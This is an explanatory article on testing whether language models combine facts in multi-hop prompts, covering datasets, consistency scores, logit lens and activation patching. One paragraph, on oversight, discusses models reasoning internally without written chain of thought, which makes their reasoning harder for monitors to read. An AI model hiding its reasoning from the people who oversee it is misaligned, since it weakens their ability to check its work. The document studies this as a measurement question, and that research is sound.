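# Comparing a two-hop prompt with its one-hop equivalent to test whether a language model uses what it knows

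## What the comparison is meant to show

A two-hop prompt is one that a language model can complete correctly by combining two facts. Its one-hop equivalent has the same answer but supplies the result of the first step, so one fact is enough. Researchers compare a model's completions of the two prompts to find out whether it uses the same knowledge when a question is indirect as when it is direct.

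*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. It is about Stevie Wonder's song "Superstition" and his mother, Lula, and uses three unfinished sentences as prompts.

| Prompt | Text | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|
| First-hop prompt | The singer of "Superstition" is | Stevie Wonder |
| One-hop prompt | The mother of Stevie Wonder is | Lula |
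| Composed prompt | The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is | Lula |

Papers call the composed prompt two-hop. It starts from a head entity, the song, and its correct completion is the answer entity, Lula. Stevie Wonder links the two but is not named in the prompt. He is the intermediate entity, which most papers call the "bridge entity".

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each of these prompts, it computes a next-token distribution rather than a single answer. This distribution gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. After the one-hop prompt, a model that knows the fact should put a good deal of probability on the first token of "Lula". To get a longer text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

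Yang and colleagues (February 2024) introduced the consistency score, which measures how similar a model's output distributions are after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. The comparison is a little older. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) illustrated it in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* with the question "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" They would ask the model for the best movie of 2022, replace the description in the question with its answer, and check whether it gave the same runtime. GPT-3 and GPT-4 models often failed this kind of check across several tasks. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether models contradict themselves, while Yang and colleagues wanted to know what a model computes on the way to its answer, which is harder to learn from outputs.

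### Three claims behind one match

When a model completes both prompts with "Lula", people draw conclusions of quite different strength.

The most modest conclusion is that the model knows the second fact, that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. The one-hop prompt already provides evidence for this, and the composed prompt adds almost none.

A stronger conclusion is that the model uses this knowledge when it answers the composed prompt. Whatever in its parameters produces "Lula" when the prompt names the singer also helps produce "Lula" when the prompt only describes the singer. This causal claim is testable because, if it is true, changing the stored fact should also change the composed answer.

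An even stronger claim is that the model reaches the fact by first identifying the intermediate entity. It would work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder, then recall who his mother is. A model that combines facts in this way without writing the intermediate step is doing latent reasoning.

A model can know the fact without using it. It may complete the two-hop prompt from a training sentence that linked the song directly with Lula. It could also, in principle, use the fact without identifying the singer, if the song's title and the word "mother" were together enough to produce the name. The two completions look the same in all these cases.

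The first-hop prompt does not settle the matter either. A model that completes it with "Stevie Wonder" knows who sang the song, but that completion comes from a separate run, and the model may not go through the same step when the description is part of a longer question. Yang and colleagues were investigating the strongest of these claims and did not treat a high consistency score as proof of it. They tested whether strengthening the model's internal recall of the singer raises the score.

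### Why it matters whether a model uses the fact

One practical reason for the comparison is knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's parameters so that it gives a new answer on a particular fact. Suppose an engineer edits a model to give another name for Stevie Wonder's mother. If the model uses that fact to answer the two-hop prompt, its answer there will change too. If it instead stores a separate link from the song to the mother, it will still give the old name, and the engineer would have to find and change every such link.

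In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named these knock-on changes ripple effects and built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, on which prominent editing methods often failed. Two of its categories consist of two-hop questions, and edited models do worst on those, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). *SUIT* (2025) later tested three editing methods on 100 single edits to facts about well-known entities. The best method scored just under 50% in one of the two categories, and all three scored zero in the other. These results do not prove that models store composed facts separately, because an edit can also fail by changing how a model responds to one wording without changing whatever the composed prompt draws on.

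The other reason is oversight. Developers monitor models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) asks whether models need to write out their reasoning or can do as well with internal computation that nobody can read. Two-hop questions are about the simplest case of this, and older models did poorly even on these. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, with filler numbers added after the question to give it more room to compute. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) puts the limit at roughly four to five hops for GPT-6 Astra, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results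 measure how often models answer correctly, and knowing how they reach their answers matters more as they get more questions right without showing any work.

### From matching answers to use

The argument is roughly that if the model answers the two-hop prompt by using what it knows about Stevie Wonder, it should complete that prompt the same way it completes the one-hop prompt, mistakes included. So if the two completions match, the model probably uses that knowledge.

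Put like this, the argument runs from an effect back to one of its possible causes. How much the match is worth depends on how much likelier it is if the model uses the fact than if it does not:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{use})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{no use})}$$

A model that was guessing would seldom arrive at "Lula", so guessing does little to raise the denominator. Guessing matters more for another prompt in Yang and colleagues' dataset, about the country where the author of the novel *Christine*, Stephen King, was born. A model that answers every such question with "the United States" will give matching answers without using anything it knows about King. Shared mistakes are informative for the same reason. If a model gives the same unusual wrong name for the mother in both completions, it is less likely to have memorised the two answers separately, because the training text would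 have had to contain the same error about the song.

The inference is valid only if both prompts call for the same answer. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function with one value per entity, so that singer("Superstition") = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. The two-hop prompt then expresses mother(singer("Superstition")), the one-hop prompt expresses mother(Stevie Wonder), and the two are equal by substitution. But if two famous singers have recorded a song, "the singer of" it may refer to either, and the two prompts may have different answers. Yang and colleagues therefore kept to facts with one answer or one best-known answer, and they concede that nobody can strictly guarantee this with real-world data.

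Two prompts that are equivalent in fact may not be equivalent for the model. Suppose a model treats "Superstition" as a Michael Jackson song. Asked for the mother of its singer, it names Jackson's mother, but asked for the mother of Stevie Wonder, it says "Lula". The answers differ, although the model may have taken both steps and made a mistake only on the first. Chen and colleagues' procedure would detect this, because it inserts the model's own answer to the sub-question, here Jackson, and the final answers then agree. Yet their definition counts this pattern as inconsistent, because the model has given the same answer to two questions that are actually about different people. That is a reasonable judgment of the model's reliability, but the pattern also suggests that the model uses its answer to the first step, since a model that carried the mistaken singer into the second step would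 behave this way. The first-hop prompt, which asks only for the singer, is meant to expose such cases.

The inference also needs the one-hop answer to show what the model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give reasons to doubt that a single answer can do this. The answer may change with the wording of the question or with the rule for picking tokens, and a model may produce a wrong answer while giving a correct one higher probability. Their alternative is to measure knowledge by ranking. Take all pairs $(a, \tilde a)$ of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, call the set of pairs $\Omega$, and let $S(q,a)$ be a score for answer $a$ to question $q$. Knowledge on that question is then the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

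$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Averaging $K_q$ over different wordings of the question gives the degree to which the model knows the fact. The result depends on whether the score is external, such as the probability that the model assigns to the answer, or internal. For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, measured knowledge was always higher with the internal score, by 40% on average in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

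A failed one-hop prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. A successful one is better evidence that the model knows it, but a model can happen to give the right name for one wording of the prompt and not for another.

Finally, the inference requires that no other route lead to the same answer, and this is its weakest assumption. Yang and colleagues expect a model's output to combine several pathways, from matching words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. They looked for the two-hop pathway but allowed that another might influence the output most. A route that skips the intermediate entity, such as a memorised link or a guess at a common answer, is called a shortcut. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, that models often take shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues warn that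 success through shortcuts can look like reasoning, and that models capable of reasoning can fail in artificial experiments.

The two completions alone cannot show whether the model used a shortcut to answer the two-hop prompt. A researcher can choose prompts for which shortcuts are unlikely, or examine what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer.

### Reading and changing a model's internal states

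Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the output of the one before, and only the last layer feeds directly into the next-token distribution.

After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation at that layer and token. A hidden state can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. In the composed prompt, the hidden states at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" are therefore the first that can combine the whole description, so a researcher checking whether the model has identified Stevie Wonder would start there.

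People can't read a hidden state directly, but the logit lens can turn it into words. It takes the step that normally converts the last layer's hidden state into a next-token distribution and applies it to a state from an earlier layer. If "Stevie" ranks high in the result, the state points towards the singer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for showing non-experts how models work, caution that this reading is approximate. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle layers, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

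Activation patching tests how a hidden state affects a model's output. The researcher saves activations from a run on one input, uses them to overwrite the corresponding activations in a run on another input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they replace one hidden state in that run with the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the Eiffel Tower state, so the top-ranked word was a poor guide to the state's effect.

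In the two-hop prompt, one could replace the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the one from "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the answer changed from Stevie Wonder's mother to Michael Jackson's, that would show that the state affects the answer. But the state may carry information about the song as well as the singer, so a memorised link from "Thriller" to Jackson's mother could produce the same change.

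## Writing the pair of prompts

A composed prompt and its one-hop prompt should differ only in that the first has a description where the second has a name. Any other difference could also change the answer. Yang and colleagues followed this rule in TwoHopFact, their dataset of 45,595 pairs of prompts. It is a good model for writing new pairs, and some of its flaws are instructive too.

### Choosing two facts

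Each fact is a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and the second fact must begin with the entity that ends the first. One item in TwoHopFact joins (*Ubik*, author, Philip K. Dick) to (Philip K. Dick, birth city, Chicago). The head entity is the novel *Ubik*, the intermediate entity is Dick, and the answer is Chicago.

Each entity must have only one correct answer, which rules out relations such as "shares a border with". In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) point out that a model that names Albania as Greece's neighbour in one sentence and Bulgaria in another is right both times. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revises their dataset, also measures consistency only on relations with a single correct answer.

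Yang and colleagues chose their relations by hand. They combined 19 kinds of description, such as "song's singer", with second relations to get 52 types of composition, such as "birth city of novel's author". Some novels have several authors, so they used only novels with one author. For each type, they queried Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit, and favoured entities with many reference links, which tend to be well known.

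They also left out chains in which the head entity and the intermediate entity are the same, because a model could copy the name from the prompt. They do not mention a similar check on the head and the answer, and at least two of their published examples would fail one. "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" should continue with "Somalia", and the founder of the organisation led by Vasily Levanov is Vasily Levanov. The one-hop prompt can have the same problem. One item asks for the city of the university founded by John Wilson, which is the University of Mumbai, so naming the university gives the answer away. It is worth comparing all three names and dropping an item if one of them repeats or contains another. (Other filters against shortcuts come later.)

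The second relation should also give different answers for the intermediate entity and for others that a model might confuse it with. If a model takes *Ubik* for a novel by Ray Bradbury, asking for the author's country of birth won't reveal the mistake, because Bradbury and Philip K. Dick were both born in the United States. Asking for the city of birth would reveal it, because the answer changes from Chicago to Waukegan.

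The types in TwoHopFact range in size from 31 pairs, about the spouses of chief executives, to 3,761 pairs, which ask for the country where a video game's developer has its headquarters. An average over the whole dataset therefore mostly reflects the large types, so it makes sense to report results by type as well.

### Filling two templates

Yang and colleagues wrote one template for each kind of description and another for each kind of question. For the *Ubik* item these are:

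$$m(x) = \text{“the author of the novel } x\text{”} \qquad t(x) = \text{“} x \text{ was born in the city of”}$$

If $n_{e_1}$ is the name of the head entity and $n_{e_2}$ is the name of the intermediate entity, the one-hop prompt is $t(n_{e_2})$ and the composed prompt is $t(m(n_{e_1}))$. Both use the same question template $t$, so they differ only in what fills it.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Description | the author of the novel Ubik |
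| Composed prompt | The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of |
| One-hop prompt | Philip K. Dick was born in the city of |
| Correct completion of both | Chicago |

Adding "is" to the description gives the first-hop prompt, "The author of the novel Ubik is".

The question template should end with words that narrow the kind of answer expected. If it ended with "was born in", "Chicago", "Illinois" and "1928" could all be true continuations, and a model might prefer one after the name and another after the description. The answers would differ even though both were correct. Ending with "in the city of" makes anything but a city unlikely. Similarly, the dataset's questions about mothers end with "is named", which makes a name more likely than a remark about the woman.

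### Checking grammar, dates and aliases

A template that reads well with a name can read badly when a long description replaces the name. Yang and colleagues wrote their templates so that the composed prompt, the harder of the two, would sound natural. Reading a sample of the filled prompts is still necessary, because awkward wording, rather than a failure of reasoning, may lower agreement.

A pair of prompts can also go out of date. For relations that change, Yang and colleagues used the facts as of 1 January 2022, to suit the training period of LLaMA-2, the Meta models they studied. One of their two-hop prompts is about the birthplace of the president of South Korea, and the expected answer is Geoje, where Moon Jae-in was born. Moon left office in May 2022, so a newer model may well give the birthplace of a later president. Its answer would then differ from its answer to the one-hop prompt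 about Moon, even if it had taken both steps correctly.

The expected answer to another item, "The CEO of X was born in the country of", is India, which was never correct. It refers to Parag Agrawal, who ran the company at the start of 2022, when it was still called Twitter. He had left by the time it became X in July 2023. The safest remedy is to use relations that do not change, such as authorship and birthplace. Otherwise, the prompt writer can add the date to the description, as in "the person who was president of South Korea in January 2022".

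Names are the third thing to check. TwoHopFact uses the titles of Wikidata pages, and some of these are ambiguous out of context. The singer of "I Wanna Be Down" appears as "Brandy" and the singer of "Let's Get It In" as "Lloyd". The one-hop prompt about Brandy's mother is therefore more ambiguous than the two-hop prompt it is supposed to simplify. "The singer Brandy" would be better. Head entities can be ambiguous too. The dataset gives Snoop Dogg as the singer of "Last Night", a title that several other artists have used. Answers can also have more than one correct name. "Lula" and "Lula Mae Hardaway" are the same woman, so the experimenter should list the accepted names before running the model.

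### The true singer or the model's own answer

The one-hop prompt can contain either the true intermediate entity, as in TwoHopFact, or the model's own answer to the first-hop prompt, which Chen and colleagues used to test what they call compositional consistency.

Their definition uses a sub-question $p$, such as "the best movie of 2022", and a question $p'$ with a blank in it, such as "What is the runtime of __?" Write $f(p',p)$ for the question with $p$ in the blank, $g(\cdot)$ for the model's response, and $\sim$ for "means the same as". A model is compositionally consistent on a question if

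$$p \sim g(p) \quad\text{and}\quad g\big(f(p',p)\big) \sim g\big(f(p',g(p))\big).$$

The first condition requires a correct answer to the sub-question. The second requires the same final answer whether the blank contains the sub-question or the model's answer to it. This gives four cases:

| | Final answers agree | Final answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-answer correct | Consistent | Inconsistent |
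| Sub-answer wrong | Inconsistent | Not counted |

Chen and colleagues don't count the last case because the model gave different answers to two questions that really are about different things. The answers don't contradict each other, but they aren't evidence of consistency either.

They tested GPT-3 models and GPT-4 between August 2022 and June 2023 on two tasks. Neither task asks for stored facts as TwoHopFact does. The first used 400 randomly nested arithmetic expressions. For an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they asked the model for the value of 2 × 3, put its answer into the larger expression, and compared the result with its answer to the original. The second used 400 questions about US geography, which the models had to translate into a formal query language. The two best models, GPT-4 and the GPT-3 version davinci-003, were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic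 and less than 65% on geography. The geography figure is an upper bound, because they only checked that a correct translation of a phrase reappeared inside the translation of the whole question.

In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model got the sub-expression right but gave two different final answers. This suggests that the inconsistency came more from the rest of the calculation than from the step that Chen and colleagues replaced. The rates are now mainly of historical interest. They also reflect arithmetic skill as well as coherence, because a trial counts as consistent only if the sub-answer is correct, so a model that multiplies badly will score low for that reason alone.

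For stored facts, the choice of name matters most when the model has the wrong singer. Take again a model that treats "Superstition" as a Michael Jackson song, and suppose that it completes four prompts like this:

| Prompt | Completion |
|---|---|
| The singer of "Superstition" is | Michael Jackson |
| The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is named | Katherine |
| The mother of Stevie Wonder is named | Lula |
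| The mother of Michael Jackson is named | Katherine |

If the one-hop prompt names the true singer, the model answers "Lula", which disagrees with its two-hop answer, "Katherine". This version is suited to testing reliability. To test whether the model uses what it knows, the one-hop prompt should instead name the singer the model itself gave, in which case both answers are "Katherine" and they agree.

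The results can also be reversed, if the model still names Jackson as the singer but completes the composed prompt with "Lula". That completion matches the one it gives for the one-hop prompt about Stevie Wonder, but not the one for the prompt about Jackson. The model may have a direct link from the song to Lula, or it may identify the singer correctly within the composed prompt and go wrong only on the first-hop prompt. The completions alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

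Using the true name gives every model the same pairs, so their scores are comparable, and a researcher who later looks inside the model knows which name to look for. But it treats the two facts unequally. Yang and colleagues compare the model's two outputs with each other rather than with an answer key, partly so that they can detect the second step even when the model is wrong about the mother. A model that gives the same wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother in both prompts is therefore not penalized, but a model that is wrong about the singer can be, unless the one-hop prompt contains the model's own answer for the singer.

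Using the model's answer also has drawbacks. The model may complete the first-hop prompt with "one of the greatest musicians of his time", which would fill the blank with another description instead of a name. It may also name different singers for different wordings of the first-hop prompt, so it is unclear which one belongs in the blank.

On the other hand, substitution needs no answer key, so it is useful for detecting errors on new questions. *Operadic consistency* (2026) does this by putting the original question to the model, then the first sub-question, then the second sub-question with the model's answer to the first inserted, and comparing the final answer with the direct one. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 1,433 questions from six datasets. It sends each sub-question as a separate query, so the model cannot see the original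 question while answering, and records an "internal disagreement" whenever the step-by-step answer differs in meaning from the direct one.

A third option is to keep only items on which the model gets the first hop right, so that both methods produce the same one-hop prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) does this for the correctly answered questions it studies. The model must complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and also name Yoko Ono as the spouse of that performer. This excludes cases where the model names the wrong singer, which can be the most informative. It also tilts the remaining items towards famous facts, for which the training text is more likely to have linked the head entity directly with the answer.

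It is usually best to run the first-hop prompt on every item and, where the model names the wrong singer, to run the one-hop prompt with both the correct name and the model's answer. This adds little work. These items can then go into a separate group instead of being counted as failures or dropped.

### How much agreement to expect

Language models sometimes change their answers when only the wording of a question changes, so the rate at which a model gives the same answer to the composed and one-hop prompts is hard to interpret without a baseline. The baseline is how often the model gives the same answer to two wordings of the one-hop prompt, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named" and "Stevie Wonder's mother is called". If the composed and one-hop prompts get the same answer for 65% of items, then replacing the name with a description lowers agreement by five percentage points when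 the baseline is 70%, and by thirty when it is 95%.

The gap between two averages can still mislead. Suppose that, out of 200 items, 140 get the same answer under both wordings of the one-hop prompt, and 130 get the same answer from the composed and the one-hop prompt. If all 130 are among the 140, the composed prompt matches on 93% of the facts for which the model's answer is stable. If only 100 are, the figure is 71%, and the other 30 matches concern facts for which the model's answer changes with the wording even when the prompt gives the name. The averages are 70% and 65% in both cases, so the comparison should be made item by item. With 200 items, a five-point gap is also only about one standard error if the two rates are treated as independent samples.

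The kind of rewording also affects the baseline. "Stevie Wonder's mother is called" changes the question template, which the composed prompt leaves alone. Agreement between such rewordings may therefore be too low a baseline, which would make the loss look smaller than it is. A rewording that changes only the part the composed prompt changes, such as "The mother of the musician Stevie Wonder is named", is a closer match. Using both kinds shows how much the measured loss depends on the choice of baseline.

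Elazar and colleagues measured this sort of agreement on a large scale. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on", each followed by a blank. They collected the patterns from earlier datasets and from Wikipedia, added some of their own, and had experts check them. They then tested models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word, and limited the choice of words to the possible answers for each relation. For a relation with $n$ patterns and a set $D$ of facts, consistency is the share of pattern pairs that get the same answer:

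$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_k(d)=\hat y_l(d)\big]$$

Here $\hat y_k(d)$ is the model's answer to fact $d$ in pattern $k$. The measure does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Over the 31 relations with a single correct answer, BERT-large had a consistency of 61.1%, ranging from 44% for the owner of something to 92% for capitals. Consistency was only 78.7% even between patterns that had the same grammatical structure and main words and differed only in things like tense and word order. For this model, a composed prompt whose answers matched those of the one-hop prompt 60% of the time would have done about as well as an ordinary rewording.

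*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that tests models on free-text answers, the kind today's models write. The researchers had a model paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and discarded any paraphrases that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. They tested 13 models with deterministic decoding, so random token sampling could not explain a change in the answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings. But in 29.7% of the sets of equivalent questions, its answers received at least two different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted).

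These figures cannot be compared directly with those from ParaRel. A set of several wordings has more chances to produce a difference than a single pair. Grading has the opposite effect, because two different wrong answers get the same grade and count as stable. A baseline for the composed prompt has to use the same unit as the comparison, normally one pair of prompts.

It also has to come from the model under test. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models answer it wrongly. One paraphrase caused an error on 7% to 8% of the PopQA questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, and at least one of five did so on 13% to 18%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 29% to 37% and 74% to 82%. Ordinary paraphrases should cause fewer errors, but 65% agreement on composed prompts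 would still mean something quite different for the two models.

### Stable answers and knowledge

A model can answer consistently across rewordings without knowing the answer. Elazar and colleagues report that a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. BERT-large gave the same wrong answer, Microsoft, to three wordings of a question about who developed Yahoo! Messenger. When the researchers trained a smaller BERT model for consistency without also training it to fill in the patterns correctly, its consistency rose to 80.8% while its accuracy fell to 16.9%.

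Consistency and correctness are somewhat connected, though. BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on facts that it got right in at least one wording, and 48.1% consistent on facts that it never got right. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) used agreement across paraphrases to predict which answers of 16 newer models were correct. On SimpleQA, a correct answer had a higher agreement score than an incorrect one about 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But as an estimate of the probability of being right, the score was off by 41 percentage points on average. On high school statistics questions, correct answers had the higher score only 55% of the time.

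A model that answers a question correctly every time may still be easily misled by context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other speakers who agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. The model may have known the facts and deferred to the context, but the drop is a reason not to treat consistently correct answers as evidence of firm knowledge.

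Unstable answers are also weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact. BERT-large answered correctly for 48.1% of ParaRel's facts with one standard pattern, for 65.7% with at least one of the patterns, and for 29.5% with all of them. Some of the extra successes will be luck, because a model with eight or nine attempts and a short list of answers to choose from will sometimes guess right. Faghih and colleagues found the same spread in newer models and take a correct answer to any wording as a sign that the model knows the fact but fails to retrieve it reliably.

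A more basic limitation is that agreement across rewordings of the one-hop prompt doesn't show that a model knows both facts the composed prompt requires. Every rewording names Stevie Wonder, so a model could answer "Lula" each time without knowing who sang "Superstition".

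## Scoring how closely the two answers agree

The simplest way to score a pair of prompts is to check whether the model gives the same answer to both, but this ignores most of what the model computes. Suppose "Lula" is the model's top answer to both prompts, with a probability of 0.9 after the one-hop prompt and 0.4 after the composed prompt. The answers match, but the model is much less sure when the prompt describes the singer without naming them. Yang and colleagues wanted a score that reflects such differences, so they compared the two full next-token distributions.

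### The consistency score

Write $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ after the one-hop prompt and $q_i$ for its probability after the composed prompt. The index runs over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, of which LLaMA-2 has 32,000. The score uses cross-entropy, which measures how badly one distribution predicts tokens drawn from another:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log q_i$$

This is large when tokens that are likely under $p$ are unlikely under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result, so Yang and colleagues average the two directions. They also reverse the sign, so that a higher score is meant to indicate greater similarity:

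$$C(p,q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p,q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(q,p)$$

The score is at most zero, and it equals zero only if both distributions put all their probability on the same token. It has no lower limit.

Yang and colleagues considered several better-known measures. Accuracy and the probability of the correct answer rely on an answer key, so they miss agreement when both prompts produce the same wrong answer. Comparing the two completions as strings doesn't need an answer key, but it misses any change in probability that doesn't change the top answer.

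The last candidates were the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences, two standard measures of the difference between distributions. They do register such changes. Yang and colleagues rejected them because both contain an entropy term, which they regard as irrelevant to consistency and liable to dominate the result. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i$$

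It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

### Agreement and confidence

The trouble with this argument is that cross-entropy already includes the entropy, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence takes it out. That divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since $\log(p_i/q_i) = \log p_i - \log q_i$, it equals $\mathrm{CE}(p,q) - H(p)$. Cross-entropy is therefore entropy plus divergence, and substituting this into both halves of the score gives

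$$C(p,q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(p)+H(q)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big].$$

This way of writing the score follows from Yang and colleagues' definition alone, though they do not use it themselves. The second bracket measures disagreement, while the first measures how unsure the model is after each prompt, whether or not the answers agree. A pair of prompts can therefore get a high score partly because the model is confident.

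Examples with only two possible answers show how much this matters. All figures use natural logarithms, and small discrepancies in the sums are due to rounding.

| One-hop | Composed | Average entropy | Average KL divergence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.413 | 0.041 | −0.453 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
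| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.556 | 0.027 | −0.583 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 4.503 | −4.559 |

The identical distributions in the first row score lower than the differing ones in the second because the model is less sure of its answer in the first row. With more possible answers, identical distributions can score lower than even contradictory ones. Two identical distributions spread evenly over 100 names score −4.605, slightly lower than the last row, where the model is 99% sure of one name after one prompt and 99% sure of another name after the other.

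The problem remains even when the one-hop distribution is fixed and its entropy is therefore constant. In the third and fourth rows, a composed distribution identical to the one-hop distribution scores −0.611, while a sharper one scores −0.583. The best possible score is −0.581, for a composed distribution of about (0.82, 0.18). This happens because $\mathrm{CE}(p,q)$ is lowest when the composed distribution equals the one-hop distribution, but $\mathrm{CE}(q,p)$ is lowest when the composed distribution puts all its probability on the one-hop prompt's top token.

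The same two rows also show a problem with KL divergence that may have worried Yang and colleagues. When the composed distribution moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), it gives more probability to the answer that the model favors after the one-hop prompt, and $\mathrm{CE}(q,p)$ improves from 0.611 to 0.526. But the entropy of the composed distribution falls further, from 0.611 to 0.500, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ rises from 0 to 0.026. The divergence gets worse because the shared answer has become more probable, which is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether the composed prompt brings out that answer strongly.

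The entropy terms also usefully lower the score when the model is uncertain. If the model hasn't learned who anyone's mother is, it may spread its probability over the same common names after both prompts. A divergence would then be near zero, indicating almost perfect agreement, while the consistency score would be low. This is a reason to take confidence into account, but not to call the result a measure of similarity.

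Comparing scores between relations is especially risky. A question about a mother's name usually leaves more plausible first tokens than one about a country, so it would tend to score lower even if the composed prompt changed nothing. Comparing scores between models carries the same risk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, used the score to study quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. They report that quantised versions of Llama3-8B had lower consistency scores than the original in early layers and much higher scores in deeper layers. If quantisation changes how confident a model is, that may explain some of the difference even where agreement is unchanged.

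The easiest remedy is to report average entropy and average divergence separately, which takes no extra runs of the model. This also helps when a researcher uses the score to measure the effect of an intervention, because the intervention might only sharpen the composed distribution.

### Other scores

Every alternative measure has its own blind spot.

| Score | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
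| Top-answer match | One completion of each prompt | Misses changes in probability that leave the top answer in place, and can flip on a near-tie |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Both distributions and a choice of direction | Has no upper limit, so one token that is likely after one prompt and almost impossible after the other can dominate |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Both distributions | Treats shared ignorance as agreement |
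| Total variation distance | Both distributions | Treats shared ignorance as agreement, and a fall from 0.10 to 0 like a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 |
| Probability of the whole answer | A chosen answer and the probability of each of its tokens | Divides one answer's probability among its different names, and penalises long names |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

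$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare next-token distributions because it is symmetric, stays between 0 and $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), and is stable when the distributions barely overlap. This measure orders the pairs in the earlier table more sensibly. Both identical pairs get 0, the two slightly different pairs get 0.010 and 0.007, and the contradictory pair gets 0.637.

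Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{V} |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. A distance of 0.1 means that one-tenth of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is probably the easiest of these measures to explain.

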